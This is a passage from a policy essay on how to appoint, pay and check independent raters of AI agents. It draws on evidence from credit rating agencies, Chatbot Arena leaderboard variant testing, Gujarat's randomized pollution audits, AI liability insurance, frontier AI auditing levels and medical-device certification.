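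Regulators responded with a power to challenge individual ratings. The NAIC can ask to stop an insurer from relying on a private rating if that rating differs from the NAIC's own analysis by at least three notches. The average gain in the 2023 comparison was just under this threshold. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA (2026), a rating agency with an interest in the outcome, reported in June that the NAIC had delayed it.

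For AI agents, the equivalent of a private letter rating would be a grade that an airline shows only to its insurer. Confidentiality may be justified, as with unreleased models. But if a confidential grade affects the airline's premium or legal duties, some public body should at least be able to compare it with the other grades.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

AI developers have already shopped for scores by testing many models on one leaderboard, rather than taking one product to many raters. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers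 traced 27 private variants to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic labs.

To measure the gain from private testing, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one small model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but a developer that could hide the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent (about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 in another). The live tests are better evidence, though they cover only two pairs.

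Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models.

Each private test of an AI model also gives its developer training data, which a bond rating does not. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, the share of the leaderboard's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, increasing the proportion of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. An agent developer could likewise use each rater's comments to train its agent for that rater's rubric.

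The leaderboard's operator disputed the study. It said that any developer was welcome to submit more models, that testing before release helps developers learn which version people prefer, and that scores for models nobody can use would have little value to the public. Earlier in April 2025, it had promised to tighten its rules after Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the version Meta released.

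The operator's point about preferences is partly right. A developer that releases the variant people like best serves its users, and that variant deserves a higher score. Only the part of the gain that comes from chance is false, and the operator can remove it by scoring the released model only on new votes. Raters of agents could similarly regrade each agent on logs from after its release. This would correct for luck, but a lenient rubric would still inflate the rating.

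Readers can't easily correct for hidden tests. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested without undermining its published lead. That number depends on how closely the variants' scores are correlated, because near-copies give a developer little to choose from. In their examples, testing 27 related variants requires as large a lead as testing 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

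That correlation is hard to estimate even when all the models are public. For one family of models, Yang and Chen got 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, but 0.46 when they used the combined score that determines the ranking. The figure rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects, rather than single questions, as the random sample in one of the tests. On another leaderboard, they compared 394 pairs of adjacent models and found that in 391 the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if its developer had tested only one variant. Shopping matters most for the few leads that are otherwise convincing. One third-place model's lead was no longer convincing if the developer had tried three or more variants.

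### Would a public register stop it?

An obvious remedy is to make raters register every engagement before they begin and publish every result, including those the developer tries to withdraw. Singh and colleagues propose similar rules for leaderboards, which would publish all scores permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that agencies disclose every rating they produce. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree to upfront payment. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront payment removes the reason to inflate a rating, because the agency gets its fee either way, but the issuer can still hide a rating it has paid for, so disclosure is also necessary. They add that agencies with guaranteed fees may put less effort into accuracy,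 so somebody needs to check their methods.

In the illustration with three raters, publishing all the scores would let readers take the average. The average has an expected value of 60, the true score, and if the errors are independent its standard deviation is 5.8, compared with 10 for one rater. Publishing just the number of raters would help much less. A reader who knew that 68.5 was the best of three scores would have to subtract 8.5, 6.0 or 4.2, depending on the size and correlation of the errors. Outside readers would not know either.

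Europe has tried part of this remedy. Since 2013, issuers of securities backed by pools of loans have had to obtain two ratings, and agencies have had to send their ratings to a public platform. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) studied 12,469 tranches and compared those from 1998–2007 with those from 2014–2018. They could not observe hidden ratings, so they looked at yields. Investors who suspect that an issuer has hidden a bad rating should demand higher yields on securities with few published ratings, while those who suspect catering should demand higher yields when the agencies agree.

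After the reforms, investors no longer demanded extra interest when agencies agreed, and agencies agreed less often (about 75% of the time, down from 85%). But signs of shopping remained, especially among securities with fewer ratings, because issuers could still obtain a third opinion without disclosing it. The study measures investors' suspicions rather than hidden ratings, and the financial crisis might have changed those suspicions even without the reforms. Still, it suggests that requiring a minimum number of ratings is not enough to prevent shopping, and that a register has to include every opinion the issuer sought.

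A register of AI ratings would have to deal with developers that compare raters before hiring one. Bolton and colleagues concede that disclosure stops explicit shopping but not this implicit kind. Implicit shopping would be unusually easy under the split design, because the developer already holds the logs. If raters publish their rubrics, it can have a language model apply each one to the logs and then hire the rater whose rubric gives the best result. The register would show only one engagement and its grade. Secret rubrics would make this harder, but then outsiders couldn't check raters for catering, which seems a worse problem.

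A better answer is to let raters grade an agent without its developer's permission. Moody's and S&P could do this with corporate bonds because companies publish detailed accounts. Issuers of CDOs could block unwanted ratings by withholding information, which made shopping easier. The split design needs a legal right of access, which would let raters grade agents without permission too. An airline could still advertise its best grade, but it couldn't prevent a stricter rater from publishing a lower one. Someone other than the airline would have to pay for the unsolicited ratings.

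The same right of access would make the register hard to evade. If the log system records each rater's first look at an agent's records, it can automatically register the start of an engagement, so a developer can't later describe a bad result as an informal conversation. The register also has to group variants of the same agent, or a developer could change one line of its instructions after a poor grade and call the result a new product. The version field in the log schema would help, but someone would have to decide how different two agents must be to count as separate.

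Compulsory publication could also discourage useful testing. A developer will be less willing to have an outside rater attack an unfinished agent if every failure becomes public. The rule could let the rater register such a test at the start and keep the result sealed until the developer releases that agent or a close variant. The public loses little by never seeing the result if the developer abandons the agent. If the developer fixes the problem and releases the agent, readers would see both the early failure and the later pass, and could judge whether the agent had improved or the developer had just kept trying until a rater passed it.

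## Who appoints, pays and checks the rater

Even if raters have a legal right to read an airline's logs, somebody still has to pay them and decide which rater grades which agent. Pollution audits in India provide the best evidence on what changes when the rated firm neither pays its rater nor chooses it.

### Auditors assigned by lottery

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the more polluting factories to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports, but almost nobody checked their work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although doing one properly cost roughly 40,000 at a textile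 plant, the most common kind, so many auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones.

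Under the new rules, a lottery assigned each plant an auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

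Towards the end, the engineers repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

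The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end false reporting. For smoke particles, auditors still put 39% of plants just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

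About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, mostly because the dirtiest plants had put less into the water. (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research centre behind the study, puts the cut at 28%.) The difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the board saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly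 over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. Similarly, an airline would have little reason to fix its refund agent if nobody acted on an honest bad grade.

### Which part did the work?

The researchers tested the new rules as one package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the lottery, the central pool and the repeat checks. The sample was too small to try each part alone.

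The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker because the bonus began a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that auditors became more truthful, but anything else that changed for those plants at the new year could also explain the jump. Tentative evidence suggests that the checks also mattered by themselves. Auditors who had recently had a surprise check at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at other such plants. Higher pay alone probably did little, since auditors with more money could have done better work at all their plants.

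Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without a lottery, a lenient auditor still gets more business; without checks, an auditor can take both the flat fee and a bribe; and without an adequate fee, an auditor can't afford to take the measurements. This argument rests on economic reasoning, not an experimental result, but it gives a legislature reason to hesitate before adopting only the cheapest part. They roughly estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

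Gujarat's experience also bears on Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, which rely on government to revoke the licences of bad private regulators. Gujarat could already revoke auditors' certificates, but the threat had little effect while nobody repeated the auditors' readings to check them.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in January 2015. The new scheme included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study. Software assigns the auditors, so officials can't choose a friendly one for a plant. The plants pay the fixed fee. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL mentions an accuracy bonus in the new scheme, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the changes as only part of what the pilot tested. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control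 Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020) shows that the board was still assigning auditors at random that year.

*Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found problems with audits of 26 industrial sites from 2017 to 2019. Only six of the audits calculated the total amount a site emitted, and five of those totals were wrong. Some air readings didn't match the board's own inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. The board hadn't asked the auditors about the missing figures, and it didn't publish the reports. Of its 513 posts, 105 were vacant. These findings suggest that assigning auditors at random is much easier to keep going than the checks that go with it. They don't show that random assignment failed, because the national auditor didn't compare these sites with plants that chose their own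 auditors.

Odisha, another Indian state, went further on payment. Under a 2017 order, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) picks auditors at random for certain industries and pays them itself. But a public body that assigns auditors can have a conflict of interest too. Mongabay India (2025) reports that several Indian pollution boards get most of their revenue from issuing permits to the industries they regulate.

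### A lottery for raters

Assigning raters to AI agents by lottery would remove the gain from choosing a lenient one. Suppose three raters would reliably score the same logs at 55, 60 and 70. An airline that can choose its rater gets 70, while a lottery gives it 61.7 on average. The rater who gives 70 also stops getting extra business for being generous. But the lottery adds luck, because two airlines with identical agents could get 55 and 70. A public body could avoid that by assigning a whole industry to the same one or two raters for a year.

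Repeat checks should work better for agent logs than for factory emissions, because emissions change between visits and a log stays the same. If a checker applies the rater's published rubric to the same log and gets a different result, the difference comes from the rater or the checker, not from the agent.

The accuracy bonus is harder to copy, because an auditor in Gujarat measured a quantity that had a right answer, while a rater of agents also decides what matters. If raters' pay depended on agreeing with an official checker, a rater that took refusals of bereaved passengers seriously would lose money unless the checker did too. All the raters would soon be guessing the checker's opinion, and the market would produce something like a regulator's score at greater expense. A bonus could safely cover facts, such as the number of payments that broke the airline's written policy, but it shouldn't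 cover the weight a rater gives them.

### What bond markets tried

Letting users pay is the oldest alternative to charging the rated firm. Strobl and Xia, in a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influenced its ratings. The two agencies also differ in size and method, but a difference in method alone wouldn't obviously grow with the fees on offer.

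Moody's began charging corporate issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did while only Moody's charged issuers, and that S&P's ratings rose to match once it charged them too.

Investors have their own interest in the ratings, though. A fund that already owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded, and life insurers gain from high ratings, including private letter ratings. Charging users is also difficult because they can copy ratings instead of paying for them, and photocopying ended the practice at the large agencies. It might still work for detailed reports on AI agents, which insurers could buy and keep private, but then passengers wouldn't see them.

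In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill, which proposed a plan much like Gujarat's for structured bonds (bonds backed by pools of loans). A new board under the SEC, with an investor majority, would have chosen the rating agency for each bond's first rating. It could have used a lottery or given more work to agencies with better records. Issuers would still have paid for that rating, and could have bought further ratings from any agency they liked.

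The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the plan with a study and told the SEC to set up an assignment system afterward if it judged one necessary or appropriate. Critics argued that agencies sure of getting work would have less reason to improve, that investors would mistake an assigned rating for an official endorsement, and that the board would struggle to measure accuracy. SEC staff reported in December 2012 without endorsing the plan, and the commission held a public discussion the next May but never wrote the rule. The plan failed partly because Congress let the SEC decide whether to act, and nobody learned whether the critics were right. Their strongest objection seems to be the difficulty of measuring accuracy, since a structured bond may take years to default, but a refund agent would give the board thousands of results a month.

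The SEC tried to help agencies that issuers hadn't hired. Since June 2010, Rule 17g-5 has required an agency hired to rate a structured bond to list the deal on a password-protected website. The bank arranging the deal must promise to give other registered agencies the same information it gives the hired one. An agency that opens the files for ten or more bonds in a year has to rate at least a tenth of them, so that it can't just look at competitors' work.

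Very few unsolicited ratings followed. An agency that hadn't been hired would have to analyse a complicated deal, often within days, without being paid. Agencies sometimes published critical comments on deals that a rival had been hired to rate, which is much cheaper than rating them.

This weakens the case for the split design, since equal access to logs is essentially the same remedy. An unsolicited grade would cost less to produce than an unsolicited bond rating, because there would be a common schema and language models can do much of the reading. But a small rater would still have little reason to grade a regional airline's agent with no customer paying for it. A right of access probably needs to come with a levy on operators that funds at least one assigned grade for each important agent.

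| Who pays | Who usually chooses the rater | Whom the rater has reason to please | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rated operator | The operator | The operator | Shopping and catering |
| Users of the grade | Each user | The largest subscribers | People can use grades without paying |
| A levy on operators | A public body | The public body | Lax checking or political pressure |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer, which wants to predict claims | Harm that nobody can claim for |

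### Making insurers pay for mistakes

In its AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, objects to the plans for independent verification organizations (IVOs) that have reached American legislatures, because developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them. It proposes that the law require developers to buy liability insurance instead.

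An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims. It therefore has a reason to investigate thoroughly, charge risky developers more and insist on precautions. A rater that is too generous risks only its reputation. The Institute for Law and AI also argues that an insurer of several AI developers would gain if one of them shared a safety technique with the rest. It compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house.

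This reasoning works well for an airline's refund agent. Fraud and mistaken payments are common and cheap, and claims would arrive within months, so an insurer would soon learn which raters' grades predicted claims. The insurer would care less about the bereaved passengers whom the agent wrongly turned away, because most of them would never sue.

It works much less well for a catastrophe. If a loss *L* occurs with yearly probability *p*, and the insurer can pay at most *K*, its expected cost is

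*p* × min(*L*, *K*).

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurer can pay at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $1 million. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't offer a discount close to the precaution's cost.

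Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses one of several proposals for finding more capital, which is to make AI firms share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. The firms might then monitor each other and set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have. American nuclear law already spreads liability in a similar way. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the reactor owners contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. But AI developers would have to let rivals inspect their secrets, and they might prefer to agree on lenient standards.

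Another source is the bond market. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make compulsory. A developer pays investors regular interest, and a separate legal entity holds the investors' money as collateral. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the investors can lose that money. The bonds would bring in capital from investors with no other tie to the developer. But the investors would need someone to estimate the risk, which leaves open who pays the rater.

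Trout (2024) would give the job to government. Developers of models above a computing-power threshold would pay a fee into a compulsory insurance programme for each training run. The fee would depend on the estimated risk, which independent experts would help to model, and the programme would also support safety research. This deals with the shortage of private capital, but a government fee that rises with risk is very close to an official score expressed in dollars, and setting it would require technical judgement that supporters of private raters say the state lacks.

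Insurers also have little claims data. Suppose an insurer covers ten frontier developers for five years without a catastrophe. Even if those 50 developer-years were independent, the insurer could conclude with 95% confidence only that each developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe is below about 6%. That range is far too wide for setting a premium. Insurers are already nervous about ordinary AI losses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by agents and chatbots. If insurers refuse to sell cover, a law that requires it would in effect ban the activity it applies to, unless the state intervenes.

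*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models a client uses, what it uses them for, or whether the controls it claims to have exist. A public evidence standard would help with this, so insurance is better seen as a possible customer for the split design than as a replacement for it.

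Insurers also compete for clients. An insurer that demands a full review of the logs may lose an airline to one that accepts a questionnaire. When losses are rare, the careless insurer could collect premiums for years before it had to pay a claim. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify clients' security. They could price the risk but did little to reduce it. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore still need to set minimum checks, or developers would shop for lenient insurers as they now can for lenient raters.

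### A company that certifies and insures

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already sells a version of this idea, combining its own technical standards for agents with periodic audits and insurance (The Cognitive Revolution, *Underwriting Superintelligence*). Its co-founder and chief executive, Kvist, who was an early product employee at Anthropic, compares the business to testing light bulbs and other household goods (Upstarts Media).

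In October 2026 AIUC began a joint certification with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. AIUC's standard requires retesting every quarter. This is much better than a yearly audit, but an operator can still change an agent's model or instructions the day after a test. Quarterly tests would work better with continuous logs that show when the operator stopped running the certified version.

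AIUC has a reason to be strict if it pays for the failures of agents it has certified. If another insurer bears most of the loss, AIUC earns money from certificates and commissions and is closer to a rating agency. AIUC also gains from a standard that many firms feel obliged to meet, and the AICPA's members gain from new assurance work.

### How far an audit can go

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends rules for auditors of the companies that build the most capable models. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and others on the team should disclose theirs. Auditors shouldn't sell consulting to companies they audit, and staff of either should wait before joining the other. Payment must not depend on the findings. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for an auditor that accepts weak terms, and a body modelled on the one that inspects financial auditors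 in the United States would check the auditors' work.

Auditors should also avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, a common warning threshold is one client providing 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An auditor that divided its work equally among six frontier developers would get about 17% from each, so *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that the limit for AI may have to be higher. A levy would ease this problem because the six companies would no longer pay the auditor directly.

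The proposal also defines four assurance levels, which tell readers how much an audit could have missed. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Problems it can catch | Problems it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic safety failures | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
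| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. At level 3, the auditor can examine anything, and at level 4, several independent teams also make surprise inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 it judged level 4 infeasible and level 3 very difficult at best, though research might make them possible during 2027. METR's study of Anthropic's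 pace of research was similar in depth to a level 2 audit but dealt mainly with one question.

The levels would also suit a rating market. A grade of B from a rater that checked the payment company's records is more reliable than a B from a rater that trusted the airline, and a published level would show the difference.

Only at level 3 must someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026 and says payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but it recommends no model because there is so little evidence. Cost shouldn't be the obstacle, since level 2 audits of ten developers might cost around $10 million a year, which is little for an industry that builds data centres costing billions.

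Many of the people who wrote these rules would profit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at AIUC, at the testing company UL Solutions, and at METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that evaluate AI. Trout, who proposed the public insurance programme, has since worked for AIUC and is one of those co-authors. Such organizations get more work if the law requires audits, and face fewer new competitors if it requires expensive accreditation. Some of the rules would also cost them money, such as the ban on consulting for audited companies. A legislature should listen to them because their expertise is hard to replace, but it should be most sceptical about rules on who may enter the market. It should ask small raters and the airlines' customers about those rules before adopting them.

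## What happens when the law relies on private ratings

If a rating only informs people, its value depends on what they learn from it. Once a law rewards holders of good ratings, a good rating also has value that doesn't depend on its accuracy. Suppose a law caps an airline's liability for its AI refund agent if an approved rater gives the agent a B or better. If the airline expects the cap to save it $1 million a year, it would pay up to that much each year for the B, even if no passenger or insurer believed the rating.

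### How ratings entered American law

According to Carrier Management (2013), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, banned banks in 1936 from holding bonds rated below investment grade (the upper part of the rating scale). This in effect let private agencies decide which bonds a bank could buy. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings in its own rules, which let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. It had to specify whose ratings counted, because otherwise anyone could have opened an agency and sold AAA ratings. It recognized only S&P, Moody's and Fitch, which it called "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Regulators later wrote recognized ratings into rules for banks, insurers and money-market funds.

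The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that ratings had become less informative since the mid-1970s, while the agencies had become more profitable and more important. He thought this was because the agencies now sold "regulatory licenses" as well as information.

Partnoy illustrates the idea with a company that grades meat. Buyers pay for its grades while the grades are accurate and stop paying if it gives bad meat an A. Then the Department of Agriculture rules that people may buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved companies may award the grade. Buyers now need the grade whether or not they trust it. The approved companies can charge more, because a newcomer with better judgement can't award the grade the law requires. Partnoy applies this to any field where a regulator's rules rely on grades from a fixed group of raters.

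Some financial products of the 1990s seem to have existed mainly to obtain such permission. A Merrill Lynch executive pointed out that an option on a risky bond could have an investment-grade rating when the bond didn't. An investor whose rules prohibited the bond could therefore take on much the same risk by buying the option. Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, called regulators' use of ratings a "chronic sickness" of the business. These examples don't measure how much the rules distorted ratings. Partnoy accepts that ratings still correlated with defaults, though partly because agencies corrected them late.

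### When a rater stops investigating

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010; published in full in 2013) models a rating agency whose ratings the law relies on. Bolton and colleagues' model of rating inflation relies on trusting investors, but the investors in this model know how the agency behaves. The agency chooses how much to spend on investigating, and the law gives investors a benefit for holding highly rated bonds. If that benefit is large enough, the agency stops investigating and gives everyone a high rating. Investors then learn nothing from the rating but still pay for the benefit through the price of the bond.

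A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows why. A rater has 100 agents to grade, of which 70 are good. It can identify the good ones by spending *C* on investigation. An informative pass is worth *v* to an operator, any pass brings a legal benefit worth *y*, and the rater can charge the full value. Honest work earns it 70(*v* + *y*) − *C*. If it passes everyone without looking, it earns 100*y*. Passing everyone is more profitable when

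*y* > (70*v* − *C*) / 30.

If *v* is $10,000 and *C* is $100,000, the rater stops investigating once the legal benefit exceeds $20,000 per agent. If the agents are harder to examine and *C* is $400,000, a benefit of just over $10,000 is enough to stop the rater investigating. Complex products are also more vulnerable in the full model. Below the threshold, a legal benefit can make ratings either more or less informative, so the model doesn't imply that every legal use of ratings is harmful. My simplified numbers would be misleading if a regulator noticed that every agent had passed, or if passing a bad agent exposed the rater to a large fine.

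### The failures of 2008 and the order to remove ratings

S&P downgraded more than 30% of structured securities in 2008, half in 2009 and more than 30% in 2010. The official inquiry into the financial crisis blamed the rating agencies for giving top ratings to risky mortgage bonds. White notes in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that the US government sued S&P for fraud in February 2013 over its mortgage ratings from 2004 to 2007. S&P settled that case and related state lawsuits in 2015 for $1.375 billion.

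The regulatory licence can't be the whole explanation, because the same kinds of rules covered ordinary corporate bonds, whose ratings held up much better. Mortgage securities were more complex, which fits the model, but their ratings also suffered from catering and plain errors about house prices.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced ratings of securitized loans with a formula, and the SEC removed ratings from its rule on what money-market funds may buy. Partnoy had proposed using credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand on a risky bond. AI agents have no equivalent market price, although an insurance premium might come close.

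Dodd-Frank also made rating agencies more liable for ratings that issuers quoted in official offering documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required issuers of many asset-backed bonds to quote ratings, and the SEC kept that market open by suspending the requirement. Raters of AI agents could also refuse to let their grades be quoted if a law made the grades compulsory and exposed the raters to lawsuits.

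### When the regulator picked the judge

Dodd-Frank's order didn't apply to insurance, which the states regulate. The states' coordinating body, the NAIC, still uses ratings to set the capital that insurers must hold against most bonds, but in 2009 it stopped using them for mortgage securities without government backing. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) studied the effects of that change.

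Under the old system, a bond's rating put it in one of six risk categories. A life insurer had to hold capital equal to 0.4% of the bond's book value in the safest category, 10% in the fourth and 30% in the sixth. The downgrades of mortgage securities would have quadrupled the capital required for them in a single year. The NAIC instead hired the investment firms PIMCO, for home mortgages, and BlackRock, for commercial ones, to estimate the expected loss on each security. As a share of face value, the new requirement was roughly

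expected loss − (face value − book value).

If a security has a face value of $100 and an expected loss of $12, an insurer that carries it at $90 needs about $2 of capital, and one that has written it down to $88 needs almost none. If a severe recession raised the loss to $35, the second insurer would lose another $23 with almost no capital set aside for it, even though capital requirements exist to cover such unexpected losses.

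The change saved insurers more than $18 billion in required capital by 2010. The share of their mortgage securities rated below investment grade rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share for their other bonds stayed at about 5%. Most of the increase came from insurers keeping downgraded securities that they would previously have sold. Insurers also bought more of the risky newly issued mortgage securities than other investors did, but few were issued. The published version of *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* adds that financially constrained insurers were especially likely to keep downgraded securities.

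The comparison with other bonds makes it unlikely that the crisis alone explains the change. Becker and colleagues also compared holdings just above and below the cut-offs between risk categories. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security if it was on the side with the higher capital charge, so the rule itself influenced their sales.

PIMCO and BlackRock are large investors and might have favoured securities they owned, but Becker and colleagues found no sign of this. The flaw was in the NAIC's formula for turning the two firms' estimates into capital requirements. Large life insurers gained most from the formula, which is consistent with lobbying. The regulators may also have wanted to prevent forced sales during the crisis, though that wouldn't justify lower requirements for new purchases.

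A regulator that chooses the evaluator can therefore stop issuers from shopping for favorable ratings and still get a bad result. For example, a government could hire an excellent evaluator of refund agents but permit so high a rate of improper payments that every airline passes. The study shows that the pass mark needs as much outside scrutiny as the evaluator, but not whether the commissioned estimates predicted losses better than ratings would have.

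### A certificate that opened the European market

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants across Europe. European law required a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national government has authorized to assess products. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body, and one certificate allowed it to sell throughout the European market. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

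In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Purchase records would have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. A rater that read only an airline's own log would likewise miss anything the airline had concealed from the log.

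The courts took years to decide what TÜV Rheinland owed the patients. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a product might not comply. Whether they owed patients damages depended on national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year. In 2020 it ruled that notified bodies could be liable to patients and sent another case back for a new decision. French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

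The EU's new Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, requires surprise audits, including product tests, at least once every five years. It also makes it harder to become a notified body. So few organizations qualified at first that manufacturers faced long waits, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028.

### Licences protect quality and incumbents

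Those delays show the drawback of strict licensing, but a regulator can't give legal force to the grades of anyone who asks. The SEC (2025) reported that a senior sales employee at one small rating agency had discussed with an analyst the need to change numerous ratings, and the agency then hurriedly convened a committee to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings. The SEC also reported that a medium-sized agency had failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to one of the entities it rated.

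The same conditions that keep out careless raters also protect established ones. A 2006 law gave new agencies a formal route to recognition, and the Cato Institute thought it could make the industry more competitive. Ten agencies now have recognition, up from three in 1975. But the three largest still had 94.15% of outstanding American ratings at the end of 2023, down from 98.8% in 2007.

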